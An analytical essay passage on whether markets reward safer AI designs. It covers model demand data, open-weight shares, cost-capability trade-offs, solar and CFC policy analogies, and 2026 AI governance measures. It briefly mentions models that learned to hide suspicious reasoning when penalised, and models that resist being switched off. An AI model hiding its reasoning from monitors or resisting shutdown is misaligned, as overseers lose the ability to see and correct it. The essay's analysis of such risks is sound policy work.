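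### Why a new model may add to the market

A safer paradigm also has to displace other systems, which new models often fail to do. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) tracks daily usage on OpenRouter around three releases in early 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet drew its users mainly from the previous Sonnet, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash grew quickly without obvious loss to its competitors. MIT FutureTech's *What Model Releases Do and Don’t Tell Us* describes the same pattern in later research by Fradkin and co-authors.

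Supplier loyalty is also strong in larger companies. *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (2026) reports that 11% of business teams changed model provider within a year, while 66% moved to a newer model from a provider they already used. Demirer and colleagues found that about half of the firms in their Microsoft data used more than one model by mid-2025, but most of those firms used one model for over 90% of their work.

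Buyers could therefore use a safer model for new work while continuing to use riskier systems as before. The model could then sell well but give the world little of the benefit *b* that justified building it.

### Open models in 2026

The shares on OpenRouter have since reversed. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) counts eight open-weight models among the ten that handled the most tokens in August 2026. The investor Tomasz Tunguz, in *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models*, puts the open share at 69.1% of the tokens he could classify. The open share rose from about 25% in January 2025 to 45% in August, then fell back to 25% by December.

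Token counts exaggerate the change, because open models are cheap. If open models handle a share *m* of tokens at a fraction *f* of the closed price, their share of revenue is

*mf* / (*mf* + 1 − *m*).

With the 2025 averages of 21% of tokens and 16% of the closed price, this gives open models 4% of revenue, which matches what Nagle and Yue observed. At 69.1% of tokens and the same relative price, it gives 26%, so closed models would still take about three-quarters. The open share of revenue may be higher, since Mozilla puts the best open model at 60% of the closed leader's price. OpenRouter's figures also exclude the purchases that large companies often make directly from developers.

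*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) says that recent open models can do many of the coding and agent tasks behind Anthropic's rapid growth. These models may still be no closer to the frontier than before. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured the lag of major open releases from the first day a public closed model had reached the same score. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when it came out in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 130 days in 2025, and Kimi K3 95 days in 2026.

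If open models gained share while their lag stayed about the same, buyers may care more about whether a model is good enough for their task than about how far it trails the best one. That would be encouraging for safer designs, because ordinary progress would let them handle more tasks. But it would help only with tasks whose demands stay fixed, and companies tend to attempt harder work as models improve.

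Raschka's figures for 3 December 2026 also convert to compute multiples. The top open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, had a score that a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. The top American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The delay formula gives compute multiples of 2.7 for Kimi and 6.7 for Ergo at *g* = 50, and 1.8 and 3.1 at *g* = 10.

A safer design that needed about three times the usual compute would then be no further behind than models developers already use. But those models attract customers partly because they are cheap, and a design that needs more compute is likely to be expensive.

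### Ergo and Muse Ember

Ergo comes close to the worked example. Amazon (2026) tested it on software tasks from its own businesses that it had kept out of the training data. Ergo completed 65.4% of them at an average cost of $1.41 per task, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 completed 85.3%. According to The Rundown AI's *Amazon’s Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026), Amazon says this was a tenth of Opus's cost, which implies about $14 per task for Opus.

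At those prices, Ergo is the better choice if a completed task is worth less than about $64. Many programming tasks are worth more, since an engineer's time can easily cost $100 an hour. But if an automatic test can check the code for almost nothing and failed attempts can be repeated, a correct result costs about $2.20 from Ergo and $16.50 from Opus. Ergo remains cheaper until a check costs about $40, or 24 minutes of an engineer's time at $100 an hour. Ergo is also 3.5 times as fast as Opus, which matters if someone is waiting.

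An average gap of 20 points hides large differences between tasks. On DeepSWE, a public coding benchmark, Ergo scored slightly higher than Opus (74.2% against 71.3%). On Amazon's own test of very long tasks, Ergo scored 20.5% against Opus's 60.1%. Retrying also helps less on these long tasks, because each attempt takes longer and many failures probably come from missing skills. A buyer could sensibly use Ergo for coding tasks like those in DeepSWE but not for very long ones.

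Even on cheap tasks, buyers sometimes choose a better result over a small saving. In *Amazon Ergo 1.0 for Agents*, the developer Adam Bien ran each model once on a program that turns a podcast transcript into titles, links and a summary. Ergo cost between $0.21 and $0.35, and Opus cost $1.04. Both finished the job, but Opus found 32 verified links to Ergo's 20 and followed the requested format more closely. Opus also flagged a personal topic about the guest so that Bien could decide whether to leave it out, while Ergo included it without flagging it. Bien judged the better results worth paying three to five times as much. He valued the flag, which protected the guest, although a podcast host also has his own reputation to protect.

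Meta's models offer a more extreme trade-off between capability and cost. Artificial Analysis (2026), in *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36…*, gave Muse Ember 36 points on the current version of its index and the larger Muse Wonder 44, but Ember cost about a fiftieth as much per task. Assuming for simplicity that one index point equals one percentage point of success, Ember would be the better choice whenever a success was worth less than about 12 times the cost of running Wonder. The same limit for Ergo and Opus is 4.5 times.

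Meta evidently expects some customers to accept that gap, but a price list is weaker evidence than sales. Neither Ergo nor Ember is a safer design, so both comparisons concern only the rule's price term.

### A capability removed on purpose

Kimi K3.1 Pro is a different case, because its developer gave up some capability for safety. The Next Web (2026) reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the company had removed cyberattack material from the training data to limit misuse. The model scored 81% on a hacking test, down from 90.5%, but still led open-weight models on the index that Raschka used.

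Most customers gave up very little. If 2% of a company's tasks require the skills that Moonshot weakened, a loss of 9.5 percentage points on those tasks lowers its overall success rate by 0.19 points, which is worth about 2 cents per task if a success is worth $10. Customers didn't need to value safety much, or even know about the change, to accept it. The loss would matter more to a firm that tests other companies' security.

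The safety benefit may also be small. Kimi K3.1 Pro is much better at hacking than the model it replaced, which scored only 33%. If attempts were independent, an attacker who tried twice would succeed 96% of the time, more often than someone who tried once with the unrestricted version. Since the weights are public, someone could also train the missing skills back in.

Still, the case suggests that buyers will accept a much larger loss in one dangerous skill than in general ability. This favours safety measures that remove particular abilities over paradigms that make a system worse at everything. It is unclear how strongly, because a lead on an index shows that a model is competitive but not how many people bought it.

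### What people say and what they use

A *choice experiment* could measure the private value of safety more directly. Researchers show each participant pairs of systems that differ in success rate, price and safety, and ask which one they would buy. They then estimate how much weight people give to each feature, for instance with the formula

value = *a* × success rate − *b* × price + *s* × safety.

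The ratio *s* / *b* is how much money people would give up for one unit of safety, and *s* / *a* is how much success rate they would give up, which is the tolerated gap. If an independent safety certificate counted as much as ten percentage points of reliability, buyers would be indifferent between a certified system that succeeded 75% of the time and an uncertified one that succeeded 85% of the time. People are often more generous in surveys than with their own money, so a good experiment would make at least some participants pay for their choice.

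Developer surveys allow a cruder comparison of what people say with what they do. In a survey by Mozilla and the research firm SlashData, 26% of 1,411 developers named security, privacy or compliance as a challenge in using open models, while only 17% named inadequate performance. But developers who had stopped using open models mentioned compliance about as often as those who still used them. The two groups differed mainly in how much trouble they had running the models.

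Worries about security were common but apparently drove few people away, though Mozilla campaigns for open-source software. Security and privacy mostly concern the buyer's own data, so developers may care even less about harm to strangers when they choose a model.

Seven of the eight open models in OpenRouter's top ten in August came from China, even though some American businesses are uneasy about Chinese AI. Amazon is marketing Ergo to those businesses. Ergo costs almost the same per task as the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro ($1.41 against $1.58 on Amazon's test), but it scores well below Kimi on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests agents on command-line work (46.2% against 63.3%). Sales of Ergo to customers who need that kind of work will be a useful test of whether buyers will give up capability for a supplier they trust more.

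### Why Anthropic's revenue does not settle it

Anthropic has made safety central to its public identity, and its growth seems to show that safety sells. It earned $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter…* (Fortune, 2026). *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* reports that Anthropic's share of business spending on language models rose from 12% in 2023 to 40% in 2025, while OpenAI's fell from 50% to 27%. Those shares appear to come from a survey by Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic.

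But Anthropic's models also rank at or near the top. Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score of any public model in Raschka's comparison, and Opus 5.5 came first on Amazon's software tasks. A customer who cared only about capability could have bought the same model as one who cared deeply about safety. In the choice rule, *S* matters only when the safer system is worse or more expensive, and Anthropic's customers have seldom had to accept either drawback.

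The spring of 2025 was a partial exception. Fradkin found that developers on OpenRouter sent more text to Claude 3.7 Sonnet than to any other model, even though it cost $3 per million prompt tokens, compared with $1.25 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Claude also scored 60.4% on a coding benchmark without its extended reasoning, compared with Gemini's 72.9%. Fradkin suggests that Claude may have been better at coding in ways the benchmark missed, or that it had a stronger brand or worked better with popular programming tools. Gemini had also just been released, at first in a free version with usage limits.

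Later that year, xAI's Grok Code Fast 1 overtook Anthropic's models among programmers on OpenRouter. This is evidence against a large safety premium, at least among these customers. A better test of whether a premium exists would be a period when Anthropic fell clearly behind at similar prices, to see if it kept its customers. Anthropic could also test for this by selling two versions of one model and charging more for the one with stronger safeguards.

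### When competition serves the user but nobody else

Competition might make AI safer for users even if they never pay extra for safety. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a doctor who consults AI models built by drug companies. Each model's goals include helping the patient recover, but also favouring its own company's drug. If every relevant company offers a model, the biases cancel out, and the average of the models' goals is the doctor's goal.

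Their general condition is that some weighted combination of the models' goals, with no negative weights, comes close to the user's goals. They prove that users can then do nearly as well as they would with a perfectly aligned model. Some versions of the result require further assumptions about the information each side has, but the simplest doesn't. In it, the user tests every model and signs up with the best one, so each developer has to serve the user well to win the contract.

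The condition can fail if the models share a flaw. If every model tends to resist being switched off, averaging them won't remove that tendency. In simulated tests, Collina and colleagues found combinations of models that were much closer to a target set of judgements than any single model was. But those models were created by rephrasing one prompt, and their errors differed more or less at random.

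The guarantee also covers only what the user wants. Suppose two systems cost the same, but the safer one succeeds 20 percentage points less often on a task worth $10, so choosing it loses the buyer $2 of value on average. If the buyer values its safety at 50 cents and it spares other people $5 of expected harm, the safer system is better overall, but the buyer will choose the less safe one. Stronger competition will give that buyer a better version of the more harmful product. This is premise 1 of the trap, and it holds even in a market that works perfectly for customers.

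### Ranges by type of use

Buyers' willingness to accept cheaper, less capable models is indirect evidence about whether they would accept safer ones. It shows how much capability people will give up to save money, and a safer system usually saves them less or nothing. The table therefore separates cheaper models from safer ones. Index points refer to the 2025 index, on which the best model scored just over 70. The last column gives judgements based on the choice rule, not survey results.

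| Type of use | Gap accepted for a cheaper model | Likely gap for a safer model at the same price |
|---|---|---|
| Routine work | About 35 to 40 index points in trivia and translation (measured) | Up to about 10 percentage points of success (inferred) |
| High-value work | About 20 to 25 index points on average in programming and science (measured); much less on the most valuable tasks (inferred) | 0 to 5 percentage points, or up to about three months (inferred) |
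| Regulated work | Depends on which systems the rules allow (inferred) | As far as the next-best permitted method (inferred) |
| Military or research rivalry | Close to none where the systems compete directly (inferred) | Close to none, or perhaps a few weeks (inferred) |

Buyers lose little when a routine task fails, so even a small private benefit from safety can outweigh some failures. A buyer who gains 50 cents from each success and values safety at 5 cents per task will accept a success rate up to 10 percentage points lower at the same price. However, cheap ordinary models already do this work, so a safer model would have difficulty competing on price.

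High-value work is harder to generalise about. The averages for programming include a lot of simple coding, which a company can give to a cheap model while keeping a stronger one for difficult problems. Toulouse School of Economics' *How should AI be priced?* describes a market model that predicts a similar division, with low-value users moving to cheap open models and high-value users staying with premium ones. On a task worth $1,000, a buyer would have to value safety at $50 to accept a gap of even 5 points. Some would, if that safety also protected them against an expensive mistake of their own.

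In regulated work, a safer model only has to beat the methods the law allows, as with the bank that must explain its loan decisions. Buyers in regulated fields appear to want formal assurance. Mozilla lists ready-made compliance with security and health-privacy standards among closed models' remaining advantages.

Buyers in a rivalry accept the smallest capability gaps, because the value of a system depends on what the other side has. A research team that finishes second may get no credit, and cheaper software doesn't compensate an army for slower decisions. Kokotajlo's factions in a cold conflict are the extreme case. Such buyers may still reject a powerful system they can't control, since a weaker system is worth more to them than one that turns on its owner, but they would have to believe in that danger before an accident happened.

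## Solar power and CFC substitutes: paying for the gap or banning the rival

Without government intervention, buyers seem willing to give up little capability for safety that mostly protects other people. Governments can get buyers to accept a larger gap in capability by paying them to choose the safer product or by banning the dangerous one. Many governments paid people to install solar panels. In 1987 a group of governments agreed to phase out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), ozone-destroying gases that manufacturers used in refrigerators, foams and spray cans. In both cases the cleaner technology started out far more expensive than its rival but still displaced much of it.

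### How solar power became cheap

In 1956, solar panels cost $1,865 per watt of capacity, in 2019 prices. At that rate, one of today's rooftop panels would have cost $596,800, according to Our World in Data's *Why did renewables become so cheap so fast?* Solar survived because a few buyers had no good alternative. The Vanguard I satellite carried solar cells in 1958, and in the 1970s people began using panels for lighthouses, remote railway crossings and vaccine refrigerators. The later buyers compared the panels with the cost of running a cable to the site, not with the price of coal power.

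Each sale helped to make later panels cheaper. Solar follows a *learning curve*, which means that its cost falls by a roughly constant share whenever total production doubles. If *C*₀ is the cost when producers have made *x*₀ units, the cost after *x* units is

*C*(*x*) = *C*₀ × (*x* / *x*₀)^−*b*.

For solar panels, *b* is about 0.33, so each doubling cuts the price by 20.2% and ten doublings cut it by about 90%. A panel cost $106 per watt in 1976 and $0.38 in 2019. The website Bergensia gives a more recent figure of $0.31.

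Lower prices also increase sales, so the pattern alone doesn't show that production makes things cheaper. Our World in Data cites a study of weapons production in the Second World War, when governments ordered more because of the war, not because prices had dropped. Costs still fell, mostly because manufacturers gained experience.

Solar also competed against a rival whose cost barely changed. Between 2009 and 2019, the cost of electricity from a large new solar plant fell from $359 to about $40 per megawatt-hour, while the cost from a new coal plant went from $111 to $109. Fuel makes up about 40% of the cost of coal power, and the best coal plants already turn nearly half of the fuel's energy into electricity, which leaves little room for improvement.

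### A subsidy that ends when costs cross

Sales of panels for satellites and lighthouses were too small to close a threefold gap in the price of electricity. Germany, Japan, China and other countries closed it for their own buyers with *feed-in tariffs*, which guarantee the owner of a solar system a price for its electricity, usually much higher than other power plants get. The government sets the price when the owner invests, so it can offer less to later buyers as panels get cheaper.

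In an invented example, clean electricity costs $200 per megawatt-hour, coal power costs $100, and the government pays the difference. The clean industry has produced 1 million megawatt-hours so far, and its cost falls by 20% each time that total doubles.

| Total clean output so far (million MWh) | Cost of clean electricity per MWh | Subsidy per MWh |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $200 | $100 |
| 2 | $160 | $60 |
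| 4 | $128 | $28 |
| 8 | $102 | $2 |
| 8.6 | $100 | None |

Clean electricity becomes as cheap as its rival after ln(2) / ln(1/0.8) ≈ 3.1 doublings of total output. The subsidy on all units sold up to that point totals about $214 million. Clean electricity keeps getting cheaper after that, and by the time total output reaches about 22 million megawatt-hours, buyers have saved as much as the government spent.

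The result changes a great deal if coal power gets cheaper too. Suppose total clean output doubles every year, cutting the cost of clean power by 20% a year, while the cost of coal power falls by 10% a year. Clean power then takes 5.9 years to match coal's cost instead of 3.1, and the bill rises to about $760 million. If coal power also got 20% cheaper every year, clean power would never match its cost and the annual bill would keep growing.

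### Policy or market forces?

Gietelink Oldenziel, who distrusts attempts to replace a harmful technology with a slightly worse one, accepted that solar was the best counterexample. But he called it "still a promise" because it supplied only about 2% of the world's energy. Habryka replied that solar and wind had had a huge effect on energy production, citing a figure of about 40% for renewables in the European Union. Gietelink Oldenziel answered that this figure was for European electricity, while his was for all energy worldwide.

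Solar power supplies a much larger share of the world's electricity than of its total energy. Solar panels generated 2,778 terawatt-hours in 2025, up from 256 in 2015, according to Ember's *Global Electricity Review 2026* (2026). World electricity demand was 31,779 terawatt-hours, as Argus Media's *Solar surge halts fossil generation rise* (2026) reports, so solar's share was about 8.7%. *Six charts show how clean power was world's largest source* (Evans and Nam, 2026) puts total energy use in 2025 at just over 600 exajoules, of which fossil fuels supplied 86.2%. Solar's output converts to 10 exajoules, or under 2% of that total.

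That last figure understates solar's share because it compares the electricity panels produce with the fuel burned in engines and boilers, which waste about two-thirds of it. Measured by the fuel needed to generate the same electricity, solar's share would be roughly 4 to 5%. Even so, the world burned more coal in 2025 than ever before. Solar has so far mostly met new demand, covering three-quarters of the growth in electricity use in 2025, while fossil generation fell by just 0.2%. Gietelink Oldenziel was therefore right that solar had replaced little, though Habryka was right about where it was heading.

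More importantly, Gietelink Oldenziel doubted that policy deserved the credit. He suspected that subsidies had done little compared with ordinary economic incentives, and he wanted someone to prove otherwise.

*Demanding Innovation* (Gerarden, 2022) models competition between solar panel manufacturers, using sales from 2010 to 2015, when panel prices fell by 75%. In the model, without subsidies to consumers, buyers would have installed 51% less solar capacity even if manufacturers had developed the same panels. The shortfall rises to 78% after accounting for manufacturers having less reason to improve their panels. The raw sales figures are consistent with these results. Japanese sales rose after the government introduced a feed-in tariff following the Fukushima nuclear accident, and German sales fell when the government cut its tariff in 2012, although panels were still getting cheaper.

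Gerarden's estimates don't show that solar would have stayed expensive forever without subsidies. They cover six years, and the improvement he could measure, in how much sunlight a panel converts into electricity, explains only 3 to 32% of the fall in production costs. Cheaper silicon and Chinese support for factories also mattered. But an MIT team using a different method to study solar's cost history also concluded, according to MIT News, that policies to expand the market had played a critical role. Market forces caused most of the fall in costs, but for decades they operated in a market that governments had largely created.

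Solar is in one respect a stronger example than Gietelink Oldenziel asked for. In 2009 people installed solar even though it cost three times as much as coal, because someone else paid the difference.

### When temporary support is enough

Whether a subsidy can end depends on how researchers respond to it. Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues (2012), in *The Environment and Directed Technical Change*, modelled an economy in which scientists choose between improving a clean technology and a dirty one. They go where the profits are, and the ratio of expected profits is

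clean / dirty = (η_c / η_d) × (*p*_c / *p*_d)^(1/(1−α)) × (*L*_c / *L*_d) × (*A*_c / *A*_d).

Here η is a scientist's chance of success, *p* is the price of what the sector produces, *L* is the number of workers in it, *A* is how advanced its technology already is, and α is the share of machines in production. Scientists build on earlier work and prefer larger markets, so a sector that is ahead attracts more research and pulls further ahead. Higher prices in the backward sector draw research toward it, but the advantage of being ahead outweighs this effect when the two technologies can readily replace each other. Without intervention, all research then goes into the dirty technology until pollution causes a disaster.

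A subsidy for clean research can reverse this. Once the clean technology is far enough ahead, scientists prefer it without being paid to. Whether pollution then stops growing depends on the *elasticity of substitution*, ε. If the price of the clean product falls by 1% relative to the dirty one, the ratio of clean to dirty use rises by about ε%. Temporary support prevents a disaster if

ε ≥ 1 / (1 − α),

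provided that the environment is in good enough condition at the start. With α at one-third, for example, the threshold is 1.5. If ε lies between 1 and the threshold, the subsidy still redirects research, but economic growth keeps raising demand for the dirty product, so the government has to intervene permanently. If ε is below 1, people use the two products together, and only an end to long-run growth prevents the disaster.

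In this model, delay lengthens the period of slow growth after the switch to clean technology, because the dirty technology keeps improving in the meantime. Acemoglu and colleagues measure the slowdown as the number of periods the economy needs, after the switch, to reach the output it would otherwise have reached in one. With an elasticity of 3, growth of 2% per period and α at one-third, their formula gives 3 periods if the dirty technology is twice as advanced as the clean one at the time of the switch, 6 if it is four times as advanced, and 18 if it is ten times.

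Later research supports the model's basic mechanism. Dechezleprêtre and Hémous (2022), in *Directed Technical Change and Environmental Economics*, review ample evidence that innovation responds to fuel and energy prices. (Hémous also co-wrote the 2012 paper.)

A safer AI agent and an ordinary one are probably close substitutes because they do the same jobs, although habit and existing software make customers slower to switch. The model therefore gives some support to subsidising a safer paradigm. It gives less support to guardrails, which complement the risky agent and can increase demand for it. The comparison is imperfect because a guardrail also makes each use of the agent less dangerous, whereas the model includes no way to make the dirty technology itself cleaner.

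### CFCs: a ban before the substitutes were ready

Two chemists warned in 1974 that CFCs could destroy ozone in the upper atmosphere, which protects people from ultraviolet light. The United States banned CFCs in spray cans by 1978, which was easy because a pump could do the same job. Replacing them in refrigerators and air conditioners was much harder. Some manufacturers began looking for other chemicals but stopped around 1981, as Dugoua (2023) recounts in *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements*. They expected substitutes to cost two to five times as much as CFCs and saw little sign of regulation that would make anyone buy them. In the terms used for AI, the substitutes lay outside the tolerated gap, so nobody did the work that might have made them cheaper.

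The Montreal Protocol of 1987 changed that. Its signatories agreed to halve their production and consumption of CFCs by 1998 on a fixed schedule. They also restricted CFC trade with countries that had not joined, and threatened to ban imports of products made with CFCs from those countries. A country that stayed out therefore risked losing export markets, and a manufacturer could not escape the rules by moving there. Amendments in 1990 and 1992 turned the cut into a complete ban and covered more chemicals. Poorer countries had ten extra years to comply, and from 1990 richer countries paid into a Multilateral Fund that covered the added costs of switching. Within a decade of the treaty, production and consumption of CFCs had fallen by more than 80%.

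The common explanation that the treaty succeeded because manufacturers already had substitutes is partly true. Chemists had known the most promising molecules on paper for decades, and some appeared in patents from the 1930s. One of them, HCFC-22, was already in large-scale production, though its toxicity limited its uses. But nobody had worked out how to make most of the others cheaply, whether they were safe to breathe, or how to redesign equipment around them.

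To find out when that work happened, Dugoua counted American patents and scientific articles that mentioned any of 14 candidate substitutes, and compared them with counts for industrial chemicals unrelated to ozone. Before 1987, patents and articles on the substitutes were few and not increasing. The treaty led to an increase of about 400% in patents and 500% in articles, or 135% and 180% by a more conservative method. Patents rose gradually, and the increase became statistically significant only in 1989. If companies had been hiding finished inventions, patents should have jumped as soon as governments signed. Consumer pressure doesn't explain the increase either, because patents rose about as much for substitutes that never appeared in consumer products.

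Dugoua knows of no grants or subsidies for research on the substitutes. Companies did the research because the treaty guaranteed that customers would soon need substitutes. Industry could accept the first targets because recycling and more careful use could achieve much of the reduction cheaply. Companies still had to innovate to meet them, which lowered the expected cost of further reductions, and governments then tightened the targets.

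This history undermines the choice that Gietelink Oldenziel offered between inventing a safer technology and banning the harmful one, because here the ban led to the invention of the safer technology. The ban also owed something to luck. The outcome of the negotiations was uncertain until the end, and President Reagan, who had twice had skin cancers removed, unexpectedly overruled members of his administration who opposed the treaty.

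### What carries over to AI

Solar and CFC substitutes both show that a cleaner product can overcome a large initial disadvantage if a government changes what buyers or producers gain from choosing it. This lesson is hard to apply to AI for several reasons, most obviously the speed of progress. Coal power got only 2% cheaper in a decade, whereas effective compute at the AI frontier may be growing 50-fold a year. A safer design that starts with a hundredfold handicap and has to catch up in three years must therefore improve about 230-fold a year, which is the 50-fold growth needed to keep pace with the frontier multiplied by the 4.6-fold gain needed to close the gap. If it only kept pace, it would need a subsidy indefinitely.

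Selling more of a safer model may also not improve it the way selling more panels improved solar. Panel makers learned by producing millions of similar units, whereas a new AI design improves mainly through research and large training runs, and a developer may do only a few such runs each year. Early niches might still help, but only if what the developer learns there also works in a model near the frontier. For example, banks that have to explain their decisions could be an early market for a readable model, as satellites were for solar cells.

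Partial replacement may also help less with AI than with CFCs. Each tonne of CFCs does a little damage, so replacing half of them prevents roughly half of the new damage, but one uncontrolled AI system might be enough for a catastrophe. Suppose each of ten developers independently has a 30% chance of causing one. Converting five of them to a perfectly safe design would reduce the overall risk only from 97% to 83%. A subsidy produces a gradual takeover by the safer paradigm, which would leave the world exposed for most of the transition. The treaty on CFCs also came 13 years after the first scientific warning, and governments had time to tighten it as evidence accumulated. Acemoglu and colleagues' model raises the same worry about timing, since temporary support works only if the environment starts in good shape, far enough from disaster.

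Measuring safety is another obstacle. A meter records how much electricity a panel produces, and a laboratory can tell a CFC from its substitute, but nobody has a comparable test for a safe AI system. If a government paid developers for high safety scores, it would encourage them to raise the scores whether or not their systems became safer. When researchers penalised models for suspicious reasoning, the models learned to hide it. Rules would work better if they limited something inspectors can check, such as how much computation a model does without writing down its reasoning. Even a measurable standard can miss part of the harm. Some chemicals that replaced CFCs turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, and governments agreed in 2016 to phase those down too.

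Subsidizing a safer paradigm pays for more capable AI, which is the difficulty most specific to the competitiveness trap. Gerarden found that 86% of the additional solar adoption caused by innovation in response to German subsidies took place outside Germany. This spillover helped the climate because it spread cheaper clean power. Spillover from a safer AI design may instead improve the systems that design was meant to replace. Suppose research makes the safer design ten times as efficient, and 40% of the improvement, measured on a logarithmic scale, also works in ordinary models. Ordinary models then become 2.5 times as efficient, which is nearly three months of progress at *g* = 50, and the safer design's handicap shrinks by a factor of 4 instead of 10.

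In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, this danger is small by assumption. The basic version has no spillover between the two technologies, though its main results survive limited spillover under certain conditions. It also has a fixed number of scientists, so a subsidy moves them from dirty to clean research. In AI, a subsidy might also move existing researchers, but it could bring in new people and investors as well. A tax on the dirty technology's profits redirects research just as well in the model, and it would bring no new money into AI. For a safer paradigm, penalties and restrictions on the rival therefore look better than subsidies, at least where the subsidised work would also help that rival.

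A restriction has to come before anyone is sure the substitute will work, as the Montreal Protocol did. It could start with a requirement developers can already meet, such as a minimum standard for how well overseers can monitor a model, and tighten as safer designs improve. The Montreal negotiators could see which products to phase out, but lawmakers would have to define an unsafe paradigm, and developers would have strong reasons to design around the definition.

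### Do the measures of 2026 reward a safer design?

Governments and companies took several steps on AI safety in 2026. These steps affect the competitiveness trap only if they let a company earn more, or lose less, by adopting a safer design, though they can be useful in other ways.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI in general) has the most prominent signatories: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, SpaceX's AI business (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). They signed on 29 September and promised internal controls, audits and board oversight. The accord set no dates at first. In December, the companies agreed to form internal safety teams, hire outside auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model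 safety'*). Minimum standards for those controls are due a month later, when the companies also aim to have independent board committees review their compliance.

These commitments remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline. The companies also write the standards themselves. A developer with a readable model might get through an audit faster, but this would win it no customers unless the results were public or a bad result had consequences. According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, the White House was considering whether to make the accord binding. If the accord became binding and auditors could keep a model off the market because they couldn't tell what it was doing, developers would gain considerably from readable designs.

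The government showed in June that it can keep models off the market. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes both the withdrawal and an executive order issued ten days before it. The order called for a voluntary framework giving the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. It disclaims any licensing requirement, but the article argues that the result is licensing in practice.

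At *g* = 50, the frontier's effective compute grows by a factor of about 1.2 in 19 days, so a developer could accept a compute handicap of that size to avoid a withdrawal of this kind. If government access delayed a release by the full 30 days, an exemption for safer designs would be worth a factor of about 1.4. Neither incentive would make a sparse model competitive if it needs a hundred times the compute, but either might persuade a company to choose a slightly less efficient model that is easier to monitor.

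A developer can respond that way only if it knows what the government is looking for. In September, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked President Trump to publish the framework, which his administration had kept confidential. As long as the criteria are secret, companies have more reason to build relationships with officials than to change their designs.

The proposal closest to the Montreal Protocol is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced it in September, and Congress has not passed it. *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI…* (Reason, 2026) reports that the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause the development of advanced AI and create a federal department for the subject.

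A ban on particular traits could reward a safer design very strongly, because a system without those traits would face no legal rival above a certain level. A pause on all advanced AI might make the world safer by slowing the race, but it would also stop LawZero's agent, so it would give no one a reason to build the substitute. Casar has since named a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress. That ban would leave room for safer products and slow the growth in effective compute that makes the frontier so hard to catch. Any national ban would need something like the Montreal Protocol's trade rules to keep the work from moving abroad.

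The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security has no such rules. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed it on 9 November. They promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share warnings about serious incidents, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (The Next Web, 2026). They set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta stayed out and lost nothing, whereas a country outside the Montreal Protocol faced trade restrictions. The Call therefore barely changes the reward for a safer design today. Its incident warnings could matter later if they provide the kind of evidence that the discovery of the ozone hole did in 1985.

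Companies could also change the reward by agreeing not to build certain systems, but doing so may break US competition law. In September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division. The Associated Press reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026) that the subscribers allege the leaders' public support for slowing down amounts to an illegal agreement among competitors. Anthropic's Dario Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver so that companies could hold safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question for the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

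How much a slowdown would help a safer paradigm depends on who slows down. If every developer moves at half speed, a design with a tenfold handicap still has one. If the leading companies paused for six months while developers of safer designs continued at the usual pace, those developers could make up a sevenfold handicap at *g* = 50. They would probably make up less, because they rely on techniques that the leading companies invent. With growth in computing power alone, they could make up a handicap of only 2.2 times. The leading companies are unlikely to accept an agreement that costs them their lead. They might more readily agree to a limit that applies to everyone, such as the proposed commitment not to train frontier models that reason mostly in vectors. That limit would reward readable designs without requiring anyone to stop, and it would need narrower permission from competition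 authorities than a general slowdown.
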